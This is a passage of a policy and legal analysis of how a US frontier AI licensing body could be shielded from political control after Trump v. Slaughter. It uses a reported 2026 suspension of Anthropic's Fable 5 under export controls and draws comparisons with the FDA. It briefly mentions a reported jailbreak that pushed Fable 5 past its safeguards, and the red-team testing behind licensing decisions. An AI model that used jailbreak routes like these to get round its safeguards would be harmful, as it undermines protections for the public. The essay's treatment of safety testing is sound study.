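# Insulating Frontier AI Licensing from Political Control after Trump v. Slaughter

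## What is a frontier AI license, and how can politicians steer it?

A frontier AI license is official permission that a company must have before it releases one of the most capable AI models of its time. Some proposals would require it before the company trains the model. Frontier models are general-purpose systems such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, which people use to draft contracts, write software and look for security holes in other people's programs. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, defines them as models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the present day, so a model can drop out of the category as newer ones surpass it.

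The idea of a frontier AI license comes from older industries. American companies may not market a new drug, build a new type of airliner or run a nuclear reactor until a federal agency approves. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) base what they call approval regulation on those agencies, meaning that a developer must demonstrate safety before getting permission. They would require approval before training, before the release of a model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a model, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy), and before the company offers access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers. A company can switch off internet access within hours, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have already copied. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a staged path in which companies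 would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and only eventually need approval, as for a rocket launch.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing the developers of sophisticated general-purpose AI models. Under their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023, reproduced in the document archive AGORA), developers would register with an "independent oversight body" and maintain programs for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules. Blumenthal and Hawley didn't specify what would make the body independent, presumably because Washington's standard method was for-cause protection, a statutory rule that the president may dismiss an agency's heads only for stated reasons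 such as neglect of duty, and not over policy. Officials without this protection serve at will, so the president can dismiss them for any reason or none. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held the protection unconstitutional for agencies that exercise executive power.

### Five steps, and the pressure at each

Suppose a company asks a federal AI agency to license a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The agency has a director appointed by the president and a laboratory staffed by testers.

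The agency first has to set a standard. For example, it might require that a model with its safeguards switched on not give an amateur a working attack on a power company's network. A president who thinks the standard is too strict or too lax can order the director to change it. This is the most defensible form of political pressure, because how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful tool is a question of values, and voters elect people to answer those questions.

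Then the testers spend three weeks trying to get the model to produce an attack. A president cannot command a test result, so politicians have more influence at this step through funding than through orders. If the White House and Congress cut the laboratory from sixty people to ten, the ten will mostly read the company's own test reports, and the evidence will be weaker even though nobody has falsified anything.

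The next step is to judge the result. Suppose the testers got a working attack in 4 of 200 attempts, each time after hours of expert effort. These figures don't settle whether an amateur would get one, so someone has to interpret them, and a phone call can greatly influence that judgment. For example, a presidential aide might call the director and mention that the company is about to announce a big investment in an important state. The aide asks for nothing, and the call leaves no written record.

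The director then grants or refuses the license. A director whom the president can dismiss at will knows that a refusal might lead to dismissal, so the president need not make a threat. If the director refuses anyway, the president can appoint a successor who will grant the license on the same test results. That would be a political override, a decision by an elected or politically appointed official that replaces the finding of the technical staff. For-cause protection guarded this step and made the aide's phone call easier to ignore, but it did not protect the laboratory's budget.

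Finally, the agency can suspend a license after the model's release. For example, a competitor might report, months later, a way around the model's safeguards. The agency may have good reason to act within hours, before anyone has checked the report, and the company loses customers every day the suspension lasts. An official with this power can therefore pressure the company in disputes unrelated to software flaws.

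Technical credibility is the degree to which outsiders, who cannot rerun the laboratory's tests, have reason to believe that the decision follows from the test evidence. A correct decision can still lack it. If the aide called on Monday and the director granted the license on Tuesday, the testers' work will persuade few people, even if the call changed nothing.

Companies may also want to steer the director. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, the process by which special interests affect what the state does. It cites work by Thomas Metcalf arguing that AI is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, the companies know far more than the officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026),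 which proposes supervising AI developers somewhat as governments supervise banks, lists lobbying, hiring former regulators and shaping the wording of rules as familiar routes to capture. It also describes an inverse danger, seldom addressed in AI proposals, in which the regulator retaliates against companies that have fallen out of political favor.

Insulation means any arrangement that makes it harder for elected officials to dictate a particular decision. It has to address industry influence as well as political control, because a licensing body beyond the president's reach would still need money, expertise and access to models, all of which the companies it licenses could provide.

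### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026, President Trump signed a scaled-back executive order on AI cyber threats. Two months earlier, the San Francisco AI company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with striking hacking abilities, and had held it back from wide release. The White House began work on an executive order, and some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, the delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives.

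On June 2, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order directing several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would determine, using a classified benchmarking process, which models are capable enough at cyber operations to fall under the framework. The order does not create an FDA-style regulator, and under section 3(c), none of this authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

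Ten days later the government stopped a model anyway. On June 9 Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners who use it for cyber defense. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Government testers had already examined Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that immediately required a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States and including the company's own employees, could have access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

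Lutnick used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license for sensitive goods and technology, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public notice and comment that new rules normally need. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out, but never one of this breadth.

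Lutnick relied on the 2018 act's provision on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation against diversion to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that regulation, and it finds the treatment of remote access just as novel. Anthropic's customers never receive the model; they send it questions over the internet and get answers. BIS had told industry in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export, and a bill to extend export controls to remote access was pending in Congress when Lutnick wrote. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published the following Monday, the law professor Rozenshtein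 (2026) nevertheless judges the legal framework at least plausible on its face and calls the facts murky.

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or another country of concern would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which was based on a copy of the letter. Sacks gave the government's side in public. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, that was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the export control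 as a last resort.

Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It said that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, and had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

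On June 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the report that had alarmed the government came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. When Anthropic reran the report's findings on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an actual exploit. These are a company's tests of its own product, and they don't show much about what a better jailbreak might have unlocked. But they do address this report's findings, and others can check the results because Anthropic named the models.

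Independent specialists mostly sided with the company. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence and criteria he had used, whether models with similar abilities had gone through the same evaluation, and "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored".

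No license existed for Lutnick to suspend. In terms of the five steps, he suspended a release that had been tested only informally, against an unpublished standard, and then did the judging himself. On June 26, two weeks into the ban, he wrote again to allow Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. In the letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, he said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place".

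Also on June 26, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), but at the government's request it limited them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step and did not think such a process should become the default. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration would approve customers case by case. News came on July 8 that the government had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. No order had required OpenAI to limit the release, and the Center for American Progress attributes its consent to what had just happened to Anthropic. That inference is hard to prove, but a senior official soon lent it support.

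Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, and customers had Fable 5 back on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the verdict, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work with its evaluators and significant computing power. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked together to ensure the model's "alignment" with American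 interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Paubox, an email-security firm, noted that he also used the language of licensing, saying they had worked to "analyze and approve" the model.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had to explain the affair to a House committee in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that, but he insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He said other departments had not reviewed the decision because an "is informed" letter does not require it, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary export license applications. He also said companies now know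 BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay away from the voluntary framework (S&P Global, 2026). The administration reportedly finished that framework in early August and declined to make it public.

### Should anyone insulate such decisions?

In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026) bases the case for insulation largely on these events. Wilf-Townsend concedes that the government had reason to worry about the spread of hacking tools. The problem was that officials acted alone and behind closed doors, without published standards, and against one company whose direct competitors may have been in the same position. The decision looked suspicious because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous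 weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. None of this proves retaliation, and the Amazon report did exist. But nobody outside the government could tell whether the decision was about security or a vendetta, and that uncertainty destroys technical credibility whatever the real motive.

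Politicians could also use licensing to do favors. Wilf-Townsend thinks it is hard to know what the market will look like in five or ten years, but he sees signs that frontier AI could become an industry built around a few "national champion" companies. The government would then have strong motives to do favors for one of them in return for something else, so insulation can appeal to people who want reliable enforcement as well as to people who find the present regime excessive. The Center for American Progress, a partisan think tank, imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other's. The example is hypothetical, but outsiders could hardly rule out such favoritism while the framework stays secret.

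The most obvious argument against insulation is national security. Judging whether a foreign intelligence service is likely to exploit a model requires secret information, and the people who have it work for the president. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal theory but accepts that the finding of a risk had a factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported offensive abilities. Speed also matters, since a panel that deliberates for a month can't help against an attack already under way. Wilf-Townsend thinks it unlikely and imprudent that the government would hand such reviews to outsiders, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and access to the courts. So the serious critics would leave the president an emergency power, but they disagree with the administration about how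 much an official must show, and to whom, after using it.

The deeper objection to insulating licensing is that it weakens electoral accountability. Someone has to weigh a model's benefits to hospitals and programmers against its use to criminals, and if that person gets it badly wrong, voters should be able to remove someone for it. The objection is strong when it comes to setting the standard but much weaker for testing, because an election doesn't help anyone determine whether a model produced a working exploit. In Lutnick's letter, a single political appointee decided both how much risk was acceptable and how much Fable 5 posed.

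Protection from dismissal may also never have added much credibility. In *Why Trump v. Slaughter won't scare off AI investment*, an op-ed from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Jamison (2026) points out that merger enforcement and communications policy swung from one administration to the next even under independent commissions. Jamison argues that stability came from Congress, agency procedure and the courts together, and that these remain. This is a fair account of the past, but the three did little for Anthropic in June. Congress had written no standard for AI models, BIS used the one instrument that skips the usual procedure, and the first lawsuit, from a customer, came on June 23, eleven days into the ban.

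Some people oppose licensing frontier AI at all. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulator would become a legal chokepoint at which every interest group could lobby, for instance to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, argues that all software has flaws, that the remedy is a patch, and that discovering a vulnerability does not justify a government kill switch. On this view, insulating the regulator might make things worse, because elected officials could no longer intervene if incumbent companies learned to control it. Yet in June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick stopped Fable 5 under a 2018 export statute, with no licensing law in place, so a country can evidently have a chokepoint without licensing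 frontier models.

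## What did the Supreme Court forbid, and what did it leave open?

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that it was unconstitutional to let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The FTC polices unfair competition and consumer fraud and has no role in licensing AI, but anyone drafting an independent AI commission would probably have copied its structure. Besides the limit on dismissal, that structure included five members serving seven-year terms, with no more than three from one party.

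### The firing and the reasoning

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse either of neglect or malfeasance, but told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities and cited his presidential authority under Article II of the Constitution. Slaughter, whom Trump had nominated in his first term, sued. A district court sided with her because the Supreme Court, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from being fired without cause. The appeals court refused to suspend the judgment, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case before the appeals court could rule on the appeal.

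Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion. Article II gives the executive power to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed and needs deputies to do so. Roberts reasoned that if deputies could use the president's power against the president's wishes, the executive branch would no longer have a single head, and voters could not tell whom to blame for a bad decision. He concluded that the president must be able to dismiss these deputies at will.

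The Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials apart from impeachment, so much of the argument rests on what the First Congress did in 1789. While setting up the Department of Foreign Affairs, it had to decide how the department's secretary could be removed. Some members thought that the Senate had to consent, since it had consented to the appointment. Others thought that Congress could choose the arrangement. James Madison and his allies held that dismissal was part of the executive power, which Congress had "no right to diminish or modify". The House struck out a clause making the secretary removable by the president, because it implied that Congress was granting the power, and put in one that assumed he already had it. Roberts treats this vote, known as the Decision of 1789, as having settled the matter. The Court had read it the same way in *Myers v. United States* (1926), when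 it upheld Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required.

*Humphrey's Executor* stood in the way. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for back pay. The justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They called the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and said that it used no part of the executive power, so Congress could limit the president's power to fire its members. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies on this basis.

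Later decisions eroded the premise of *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court held in 1976 that suing on the government's behalf is an executive act, and in 1983 that making rules to govern private conduct is too. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down for-cause removal protection for the single director of an agency. Roberts wrote that by 2026 all that remained of *Humphrey's Executor* was the observation that a body with no executive power need not answer to the president, and added, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

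Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, disputed the majority's history. She argued that the House in 1789 debated whether the president could dismiss an officer without the Senate's consent, but never voted on whether Congress could limit the reasons for dismissal. She quoted Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar whose work Roberts also cites, who wrote that the Decision of 1789 did not deny Congress that authority. She also pointed to early bodies with some independence, such as the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt and had the chief justice and the vice president among its five members. Roberts replied that the two questions are the same, because if dismissal belongs to the executive power, Congress can no more restrict it than it can restrict pardons. Sotomayor seems to have the stronger argument about what the House voted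 on, and Roberts's reply works only if one already accepts his reading of Article II. But six justices adopted that reading, so Congress has to legislate under it.

### Which steps of licensing are executive?

Roberts declined to define the outer limits of executive power, but he gave a working test. When an agency "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, he wrote, "it exercises executive power". He found that the FTC did so in three ways. It makes rules with the force of law, such as those defining unfair or deceptive business practices. It investigates companies and judges cases against them in-house, and it can order a company to comply or face fines before any court has heard the case. It also files civil suits for the United States and chooses what remedy to seek. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*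 (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, concludes that Congress likely can no longer protect members of commissions with powers like these from being removed without cause.

A frontier AI licensing agency would have to use most of these powers. If Congress told it to refuse any model that poses an unreasonable risk, the agency would have to decide what "unreasonable" means and bind developers to that definition, just as the FTC decides what "unfair" means. Granting or refusing a license, or suspending one after release, applies the statute to a particular company, which American administrative law classes as adjudication. A license requirement would also have little effect unless somebody could fine or sue developers that ignored it. The officials who set the standard, decide on applications and suspend licenses would almost certainly be removable by the President at will.

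It is arguable whether Congress can still insulate the testing of AI models from presidential control. Roberts noted that some offices created by Congress carry no executive power, and he cited a passage from *Buckley v. Valeo*, the 1976 case on the Federal Election Commission, that contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress do its own work. A laboratory that measured how often a model produces a working cyberattack and published the number would bind nobody, and would look much more like an adviser than like the FTC.

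This argument has two problems. The *Buckley* passage is about helping Congress, whereas a licensing laboratory would be helping an agency enforce a law. And when Roberts called the FTC's in-house judgments executive, he mentioned its investigations of businesses alongside them. A laboratory that could force a developer to hand over an unreleased model would resemble an FTC investigator. The argument for protecting the laboratory's head is therefore strongest if the laboratory only finds facts, cannot compel anyone, and reports its results to Congress or the public.

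The hardest step to classify is judging a result such as the 4 working attacks in 200 attempts. If Congress made the testers' judgment advisory, they would not be executing the law, and Congress would have a fair chance of protecting them from removal. But the director could still reject their advice on the president's instructions. If Congress made their judgment binding, so that a finding of "fail" blocked the license, the testers would be applying a statute to a private company, which is execution under Roberts's test. So the more weight Congress gives to a technical finding, the weaker the constitutional case for protecting the person who makes it.

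Congress could still write for-cause protection into an AI statute and hope that the Court would make an exception. A footnote in the Supreme Court opinion suggests that the Court would probably strike out the protection and leave the rest of the statute standing, as it usually does when it finds a limit on dismissal unconstitutional. Lawmakers who had agreed to a powerful AI commission only because it was independent would then have a powerful commission whose members served at will.

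### What the justices reserved

Roberts listed the undecided questions in one short part of the opinion. Justice Clarence Thomas joined everything except that part and did not explain why. That part therefore has five votes from the majority, although the three dissenters would allow more protection from removal than Roberts does.

Roberts left room for functions that Americans have traditionally handled outside the executive branch. His example was the Federal Reserve, to the extent that it follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the Federal Reserve's governors based on that history.

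He also left specialized courts such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, whose judges lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges, out of the ruling. The government's lawyer had conceded at argument that they raise a "different set of questions". This might matter for AI if Congress created a tribunal to hear appeals from developers whose applications the agency had refused. The Court once protected a body of roughly this kind, the War Claims Commission, which decided compensation claims from people imprisoned or interned in the Second World War. But that 1958 decision relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, and Sotomayor asks why such judges should be exempt when the majority counts in-house adjudication as executive, a question the opinion does not answer. A tribunal would look more like a court if it only heard appeals than if it issued licenses itself, as a licensing agency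 does.

The majority did not address lower-ranking officials, and this gap may matter most for testers. The Constitution distinguishes principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries and FTC commissioners, from "inferior officers", who hold significant authority but work under a superior. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), which concerned a naval cadet engineer, the Court held that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, it may also restrict that officer's dismissal. Ordinary employees rank below officers, and most have civil service protection by statute.

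Sotomayor doubts that *Perkins* is safe. Roberts relied on Madison's chain of dependence, which runs from the lowest officers up to the president, and an inferior officer protected from removal breaks that chain just as a protected commissioner does. At oral argument, the government did not deny that its reasoning extended to inferior officers. Still, the Court has not overruled *Perkins*, and lower courts must follow it until the Court does.

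### Rulings since June

Lower courts have begun to decide questions that *Slaughter* left open, mostly in cases where the administration fired officials by citing Article II instead of the reasons civil service law requires. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the first of these rulings. Mary Comans was chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), where she supervised about 450 people and a budget of roughly $45 billion. The administration fired her in February 2025 and argued, after *Slaughter*, that Congress could not protect anyone with executive power from being fired. Judge Michael Nachmanoff, of the federal district court in eastern Virginia, rejected this argument. He asked whether the restriction on firing her impeded the president's ability to do his constitutional duty, and answered with "a clear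 'no'".

Baker and colleagues think Nachmanoff was right because a superior can override an inferior officer and the president can dismiss the superior, so the president keeps control even if the inferior officer's job is protected. By this reasoning, Congress could protect the head of a testing laboratory within the Commerce Department, provided that the secretary could overrule the laboratory's findings. The secretary could still overrule a result for political reasons, but the head of the laboratory could report an unwelcome result without losing the job, so the secretary would have to overrule it rather than keep it from being written down. This would help the laboratory's technical credibility somewhat, especially if Congress also required publication.

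Whether a tester counts as an officer or an employee may matter a great deal if the justices ever discard *Perkins*. Nachmanoff doubted that Comans was an officer. Baker and colleagues think she probably was. The deciding factor for them was her small power under FEMA's regulations to approve certain disaster costs, not her staff or budget. By the same reasoning, a chief tester who can declare that a model has failed looks like an officer, while a colleague of equal rank who only writes up the measurements looks like an employee.

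A fired tester would also need somewhere to appeal. Federal employees must normally appeal dismissals to the Merit Systems Protection Board. On June 30, the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by the board's former chairwoman, Cathy Harris, leaving in place a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington that the president may dismiss the board's members at will. The remaining members have already held, in the case of two fired immigration judges, that the board has no jurisdiction when an agency fires someone under Article II and can characterize that person as an inferior officer. So the official most likely to need a hearing would start before a board that the president controls and that has accepted his theory of the removal power.

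Some fired federal employees have reached a federal court directly. Nachmanoff let Comans sue because the government had relied on Article II alone, and the board's jurisdiction covers dismissals under the civil service statute. Judge Jesse Furman, in New York, took the same view in *Comey v. Department of Justice*, and in October ruled that Article II firings violate both civil service law and the separation of powers. Accepting the government's argument, he wrote, would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". Erich Wagner reported the ruling for the federal workforce news site Government Executive in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law* (2026). In early December another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge go ahead, according to Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing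 of immigration judge* (2026).

These are decisions of single trial judges, and appeals courts may reverse them. The bigger test is the case of the two immigration judges, *Jackler and Jaroch v. Merit Systems Protection Board*. In June the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board, agreed to hear it. Wagner (2026) writes in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* that the circuits reserve full-court hearings for their most important cases. As of October 27, oral argument was less than two months away, according to *Quick Take* (2026) by Jennifer Ricketts of the advocacy group Justice Connection. Ricketts considers *Jackler* perhaps the best available case for defending the civil service before the Supreme Court. She fears that *Rogoff v. Trump*, which is moving quickly through the Ninth Circuit, will reach the Court first and produce a worse result. If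 Congress writes a licensing law in early 2027, it might have to design the laboratory's job protections without knowing whether *Perkins* will survive.

### Were the agencies ever independent?

Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor* when it built agencies to be free of presidential control. Roberts answered that independent agencies are still subject to politics, and that protecting their officials does not bring the country to "a promised land of technocratic governance". The agencies still need money from Congress and their members still have to face its committees, so they come to depend on Congress instead of the president. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters, in which she wrote that shielding an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it.

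Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in a concurring opinion, using the career of William Humphrey, whose case protected expert commissioners for ninety years. Humphrey was not an obvious expert himself. He was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race, and he seems to have got his seat at the FTC in 1925 through loyalty to the Republican party, and perhaps through his ties to lumber companies in the Northwest that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

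This shows that for-cause protection does little against regulatory capture and may even keep a captured official in office. It doesn't follow that dismissal at will gives better results, and neither Roberts nor Gorsuch compared how protected and unprotected agencies behave. A developer that wanted lenient treatment from an AI commission could lobby a congressional committee, but a committee has to work through budgets and hearings, which are slower and more public than a call from the White House.

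Sotomayor agreed that presidents had always influenced these agencies. The president usually picks the chair, and the White House budget office can press agencies through their funding. She also observed that the FTC's priorities plainly shifted from one administration to the next. She saw this as a reason to leave the arrangement alone, since it balanced accountability against stability and impartiality. But the shifts also suggest that commissioners protected from removal were already responding to elections to some degree.

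Her more practical argument was that the other safeguards Congress had combined with for-cause protection do little without it. The president could fire every commissioner from the other party, despite the rule that no more than three may come from one party, and could cut short the long, staggered terms. When she wrote, the five-seat FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans. An AI statute that kept the bipartisan seats but dropped the for-cause clause would have the same problem, unless quorum or voting rules stopped the agency from acting without its minority members.

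Gorsuch joined the majority in full but worried about the consequences. He argued that Congress had given the commissions power to make rules and judge disputes quite possibly because it believed the president could not control them. Now that the president can, he wrote, "The ability to judge disputes in-house remains, but now the house is white." He was especially concerned about the combined use of these powers. A company out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, he wrote, but he asked whether it could also survive a hostile FTC rule and a prosecution for a new securities crime. Congress would find it hard to take the powers back, because a president would probably veto the attempt and an override requires a two-thirds majority in both houses.

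Gorsuch's remedy was for the courts to enforce other limits, including the rule that Congress may not delegate its lawmaking power and the requirement that an agency have clear authorization for any extraordinary power it claims. Frontier AI licensing would be a new power, so lawmakers could at least grant it knowing that the president would control it. But if they later wanted to take it back, they would face the same veto. And if their only standard were "unreasonable risk", the law would be the kind of open-ended mandate that Gorsuch wants the courts to police.

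### Control without dismissal

A president can also direct an agency without threatening to fire anyone. In February 2025, a month before he fired Slaughter, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. Ordinary executive agencies had for decades sent their most important draft rules for review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a part of the White House budget office. Under the order, independent commissions now also had to do so before issuing such rules, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The order also told the budget office to check the commissions' spending against the president's priorities, and it made the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch.

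Under the order, White House reviewers could hold back a safety standard they disliked at the imaginary agency, and budget officials could move money away from testing. The review covers general rules, so it would not formally reach a decision on a single model. The clause on legal interpretation would reach such decisions, because each one depends on what "unreasonable risk" means, and the attorney general could tell the director what it means. Before *Slaughter*, a protected commissioner could have defied the order and left the president to prove that defiance amounted to neglect of duty. A director who serves at will could be fired without that proof. Even a director with for-cause protection would have to contend with the order, unless Congress exempted the agency by statute.

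The president can gain control over the laboratory's staff in a similar way. Civil service protection does not cover positions of a "policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character", and the executive branch decides which positions those are. Gorsuch cited a 2026 regulation that moved tens of thousands more positions into that category, in both executive and independent agencies. Baker and colleagues report that the administration has already applied it to the lawyers who draft the Merit Systems Protection Board's decisions. If a future administration decided that judging a result of 4 successful attacks in 200 was a matter of policy, the testers could lose their protection even if *Perkins* remained good law.

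## How have other safety licensers fared without protection from dismissal?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and vaccines companies may sell in the United States, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides which reactors they may build and run. Presidents have always been able to dismiss the FDA's commissioner at will. The NRC's five commissioners serve five-year terms, and its founding statute of 1974 let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same protection that the Supreme Court struck down for the FTC. Yet for decades both agencies had a worldwide reputation for strictness. A licenser can evidently be credible without for-cause protection, at least while presidents choose to leave it alone. Since 2025 the Trump administration has intervened in both agencies.

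### What the FDA had instead

The FDA has almost no legal insulation from political control. The law gives the power to approve drugs to the health secretary, a cabinet member, who delegates it to the commissioner, who delegates it to career scientists. The secretary or the commissioner could take it back, but by custom they almost never did. Robert Califf, the commissioner under President Biden, said in 2024 that career civil servants made 99.95% of the agency's decisions on individual products, according to CBS News in *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots*. Notorious exceptions include the health secretary's refusal in 2011 to let younger girls buy the Plan B contraceptive without a prescription.

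The custom owes a good deal to thalidomide. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, refused to clear the sedative because the manufacturer's safety evidence was thin. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Two years later Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works, with "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies. Since then reviewers have had a published standard to cite when either side presses them. Companies usually discuss a trial's design with the agency before starting it, so both know beforehand what would count as success.

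The FDA also holds public meetings on difficult products, where outside experts question the company and FDA staff and then vote. The agency doesn't have to follow these votes, but it went against only 16% of them between 2020 and 2024, according to an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026).

Drug companies had a commercial reason to put up with the FDA's demands. Doctors and patients can't rerun a trial, so they rely on the agency's judgment, and a company would struggle to sell a drug that the FDA seemed to have approved under pressure. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that much of the agency's power came from its standing with doctors, scientists, companies, Congress and other audiences.

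### The vaccine guidance of 2020

In the autumn of 2020, President Trump wanted a COVID vaccine quickly and had suggested that one might arrive before the November 3 election. At a White House briefing with Trump in August, FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn had badly overstated the benefit of treating patients with blood plasma, and he had to correct himself. In a September poll by the health research group KFF, 62% of Americans worried that political pressure would make the FDA rush a vaccine through.

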